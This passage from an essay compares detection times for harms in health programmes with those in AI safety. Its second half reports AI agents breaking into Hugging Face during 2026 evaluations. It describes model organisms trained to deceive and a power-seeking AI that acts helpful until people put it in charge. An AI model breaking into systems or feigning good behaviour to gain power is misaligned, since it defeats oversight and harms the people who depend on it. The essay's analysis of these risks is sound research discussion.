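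Other harms never reach the second step, because researchers look only for the outcomes they have chosen. The measles trials set out to study antibodies and protection against measles, and researchers found the extra deaths only because they kept following the children. AVENIR II will measure child deaths, resistance, side effects, clinic visits and costs. Its surveyors will also record every pregnancy a woman has had, so researchers could study whether births fall when more children survive, although this isn't a planned outcome.

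These trials don't measure how many chickens the surviving children eat. Researchers could add questions about diet, but effects on wild animals would be much harder to find. DiGiovanni considers supporting life-saving charities to reduce the number of wild invertebrates, and thinks the charities' data would be too coarse to reduce uncertainty about the effect. For a donor who counts effects on animals, a health programme with excellent monitoring may still do large harm that nobody will ever detect.

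### Detection times in AI safety

The break-ins during AI evaluations in 2026 were discovered quickly by comparison. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August report. Anthropic took longer, and the breaches it disclosed at the end of July went back to April. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the messages the agents had sent each other, so they didn't need a comparison group to work out who was responsible.

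| Possible harm | When it began | When someone measured it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-titre measles vaccine | About 1987 | By January 1990 | WHO withdrew its recommendation in June 1992 |
| Fluid boluses | Unknown | By 2011 | One charity changed its guideline in 2012, but WHO kept boluses for some children |
| Arsenic in tubewells | 1970s | 1993 | National testing in the early 2000s, with many people still exposed |
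| Cambridge-Somerville programme | 1939–45 | 1975–79 | None possible, as the programme had ended |
| Corn ethanol mandate | After 2007 | 2008, in a disputed model | Mandate still in force |
| Break-ins during AI evaluations | April to July 2026 | By July 2026 | Pauses of a few weeks |
| Higher risk of an AI catastrophe | Unknown | No accepted method | None |

A higher risk of catastrophe, by contrast, has no visible effect until the catastrophe happens, and years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a safety practice either leaves the yearly risk at 1% or doubles it to 2%, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe is 82% in the first case and 67% in the second. After 20 such years, an observer should therefore be only 55% confident that the practice is harmless, and if the catastrophe happens, it is too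 late to change the practice.

The last step is difficult even when the harm isn't catastrophic. A ministry can stop handing out a drug, but a safety researcher who has published a technique that speeds up AI progress can't stop others from using it.

### Feedback and proxies

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said AI safety had moved from frustrating work with little feedback to well-scoped projects. He listed 39 that he would like to see, and said that in many of them "you'll know if you solved it".

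One example is research on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately train to behave badly. A team might train a model to deceive its users, then test a method for detecting deception on it. Because they know what they trained the model to do, they can check whether the method works. Similarly, a company that builds a filter against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) can count how many still succeed.

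This is consistent with Karnofsky's near-even odds, from the same interview, because someone can be sure that a filter blocks jailbreaks and still have little idea whether blocking them will improve the next several billion years.

The objection is that such feedback measures proxies, which are easy to measure and which researchers hope will track the outcome they care about. DiGiovanni raises this objection about animal welfare, where he wants feedback on direct outcomes. For example, a campaign can count the new researchers it has attracted without knowing whether they will ever help an animal.

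In two of the medical cases, a proxy improved while deaths rose. The high-titre measles vaccine gave babies the intended antibodies, but more girls died. In FEAST, signs of shock cleared up better in children who received boluses, but those children were more likely to die. Doctors relying on either proxy would have concluded that the treatment was working. Researchers discovered the mistakes because they also counted deaths, but nobody can check an AI safety method against a count of catastrophes.

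Karnofsky describes how an AI system's good behaviour could be misleading. A power-seeking system might do best by being helpful and honest, and never giving anyone a reason for suspicion, until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Until then, its record would look the same as a safe system's. Model organisms help with this problem only if deception that researchers train into a model resembles deception that arises by accident.

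He answers part of the objection. In his hopeful scenario, fairly simple measures are enough to get useful work out of AI systems of roughly human ability, and those systems then do the equivalent of millions of years of human work, including research on how to make more powerful systems safe. Today's tests would then only have to predict whether people can safely use the next few generations, not how a superhuman system will behave. Tests on current models are more likely to be informative about those generations, because they will be more like current models and people may survive their failures and learn from them. But the plan depends on those AI systems doing the later research honestly, and people would have to judge that partly by how well the systems appear to behave.
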